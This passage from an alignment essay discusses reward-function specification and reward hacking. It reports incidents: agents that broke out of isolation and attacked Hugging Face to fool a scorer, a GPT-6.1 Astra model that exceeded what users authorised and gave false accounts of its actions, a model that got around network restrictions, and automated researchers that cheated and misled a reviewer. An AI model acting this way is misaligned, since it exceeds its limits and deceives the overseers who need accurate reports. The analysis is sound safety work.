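where $m$ is the machinery the animal already has. At a hundredth of a bit per generation, 100,000 generations allow 1,000 bits. Biologists would then find only motivations that cost less than 1,000 bits, even if animals would have benefited from more expensive ones. Looking at what someone has bought tells you little about what they couldn't afford.

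Unlike evolution, developers choose a value first and then find out how much information it takes to specify. For example, they may want an AI to do what its users would approve of if they understood everything it was doing. No animal motivation shows that a few bits are enough to specify this value. It has no simple visible cue like a coral snake's rings, and users often won't understand what the AI is doing. An AI that already has the relevant concepts may need only a few more bits, but this would have to be tested in experiments on AI.

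It also doesn't follow that more information would be useless just because a little was enough for some motivations. By Worden's measure, each extra bit halves the spread of a trait. As a simple model, let the remaining error after $b$ bits be

$$e = e_0 + 2^{-b},$$

where $e_0$ is the error that comes from an unreliable cue. If $e_0$ is 0.2, going from 5 bits to 10 reduces the total error only from 0.231 to 0.201. If $e_0$ is zero, the same 5 bits reduce it from 0.031 to 0.001. The mouse's fear of overhead shadows probably resembles the first case, because a harmless bird and a hawk can look much alike from below. In AI training, $e_0$ would come from mistakes in the rewards and examples, so a wider channel would help most where developers can already judge behaviour accurately.

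### A short reward function that nobody has written

Byrnes believes that compact reward functions can produce good motivations, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines an AI that learns much as a human brain does and asks what reward function its developers should write. Humans show that some reward function can lead to kindness, at least sometimes, but he calls the question of what code would do this in an AI "an unsolved problem".

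Byrnes starts from two rewards that he thinks people have. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant to think that people we like think well of us, and over time it leads to pride and respect for social norms. He thinks people also have drives to provoke their enemies and to enjoy their enemies' suffering, and he would leave these drives out of an AI.

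A powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward might drug everyone into permanent bliss. Approval Reward should discourage this, because it leads people to respect what others want. But an AI that wanted admiration might manipulate people into admiring it.

Byrnes was long unsure whether Approval Reward would still work in an AI much more powerful than people. He says he stays honest partly because he imagines the shame of getting caught, and a far more capable AI could be certain that nobody would catch it. But some people care how they would appear to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom they have no way to deceive. An AI that took pride in how it would appear to such an observer would have less reason to deceive anyone.

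Another problem is whom the AI would care about. Byrnes thinks human sympathy begins with simple detectors for things like faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. An AI with similar detectors might not care about some people, or might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

A longer specification could exclude teddy bears from sympathy. But people disagree about whether flies deserve it, so developers would have to decide what they want before extra bits could help with that case. Human drives also developed alongside a human body, culture and pace of learning. The same short reward function might produce different values in an AI, because the AI would have different machinery and experience.

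### Agents that pursued the score

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Suppose that the score $S$ is the sum of what the developers want, $G$, and the scorer's mistakes, $E$. The slope for each parameter is then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta_i} + \frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

Gradient descent uses only the total score, so it trains the network to exploit scoring mistakes as readily as to do the task. A separate slope for each of a billion parameters doesn't help distinguish the two.

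Suppose a task is impossible to do honestly, and a cheat earns one point if the scorer misses it, which happens one time in ten. Honesty earns nothing and cheating earns 0.1 points on average, so training favours cheating. If the developers subtract $q$ points for every cheat the scorer catches, cheating earns $0.1 - 0.9q$ on average. This is negative once $q$ is above about 0.11, so adding one number to the reward function can remove the incentive to cheat. But if the scorer catches only one cheat in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 99 points, and if it catches none, no penalty will work. The developers would then have to give the scorer better evidence of what the agent did, because a longer list of rules wouldn't help it detect cheating.

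In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular weakness to break into a program. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to break into that way. During the test, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack.

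The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. They had already worked out the answers by a forbidden route, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting those answers.

The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, so a missing concept can't explain what they did. A shortage of parameters is also an unlikely explanation. Earlier training may have rewarded passing scores more reliably than keeping to the rules, but this is a guess, because the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has urged AI companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them.

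A desire for a high score also doesn't explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues mention an OpenAI researcher who noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. That cooperative tendency may have spread to a situation where nobody wanted it.

The incident is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. The investigators studied agents that had used the message board, and about 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. They also had to rely heavily on another AI model to read the transcripts, and they found that it made mistakes.

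A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had a related problem. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests it went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits.

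One possible reason is that an agent can learn to push past obstacles without learning to distinguish a technical fault from a deliberate limit. If so, developers would need training tasks in which the two require different behaviour. OpenAI still plans to investigate the cause, so other explanations are still possible.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks. All these models learned by gradient descent, so if precision depended mainly on bandwidth, we might expect newer models to respect limits better. But GPT-6 Astra may also have been better at carrying out attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate a change in values.

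These cases also bear on Miller's point about failures. Developers can discard a bad model much faster than selection can remove a bad gene, but a failure has minor consequences only if it stays inside the laboratory. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours.

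### Training away specific failures

Developers can reduce many known failures with fairly little training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to do this. The agents worked on ten problems in small language models, including deception, reward hacking and *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). They proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, looked at the score and tried again.

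For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training had closed:

$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

They then combined the three to five tests for each problem with a geometric mean, $(c_1c_2\cdots c_n)^{1/n}$. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, its ordinary average is 60% but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by perfecting one test and ignoring the others.

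For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods usually also worked in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts. Earlier in the year, in *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had also used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.

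Chen and colleagues found that larger training sets did not improve the scores, and that optimising for a single test did not generalise. The variety of situations in which they measured behaviour seems to have mattered more than the amount of training data. Extra bits that all concern one test apparently don't make a value more precise in other situations.

They also tried the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher. Pope and Belrose have argued that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, and this is a small test of that idea. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit covering all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. If each example had 2,000 characters, the set would take 4.8 megabytes, less than Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes for the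 brain's wiring.

Like the results with small adapters, this supports the hope for compact specifications only in a model that has already learned a great deal. The early version had also received some alignment training before the experiment began. Sonnet 5 chose the training examples by how they affected results on the same kind of audit used for the final score, so the score may be too favorable.

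The automated researchers sometimes pursued the score themselves. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier result. In others, agents imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their plans. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but the human researchers acknowledge that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

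This kind of training needs a test for each problem, so it can't remove a failure that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies use to make agents more capable and persistent. GPT-6.1 Astra became better at finishing tasks but worse at respecting limits.
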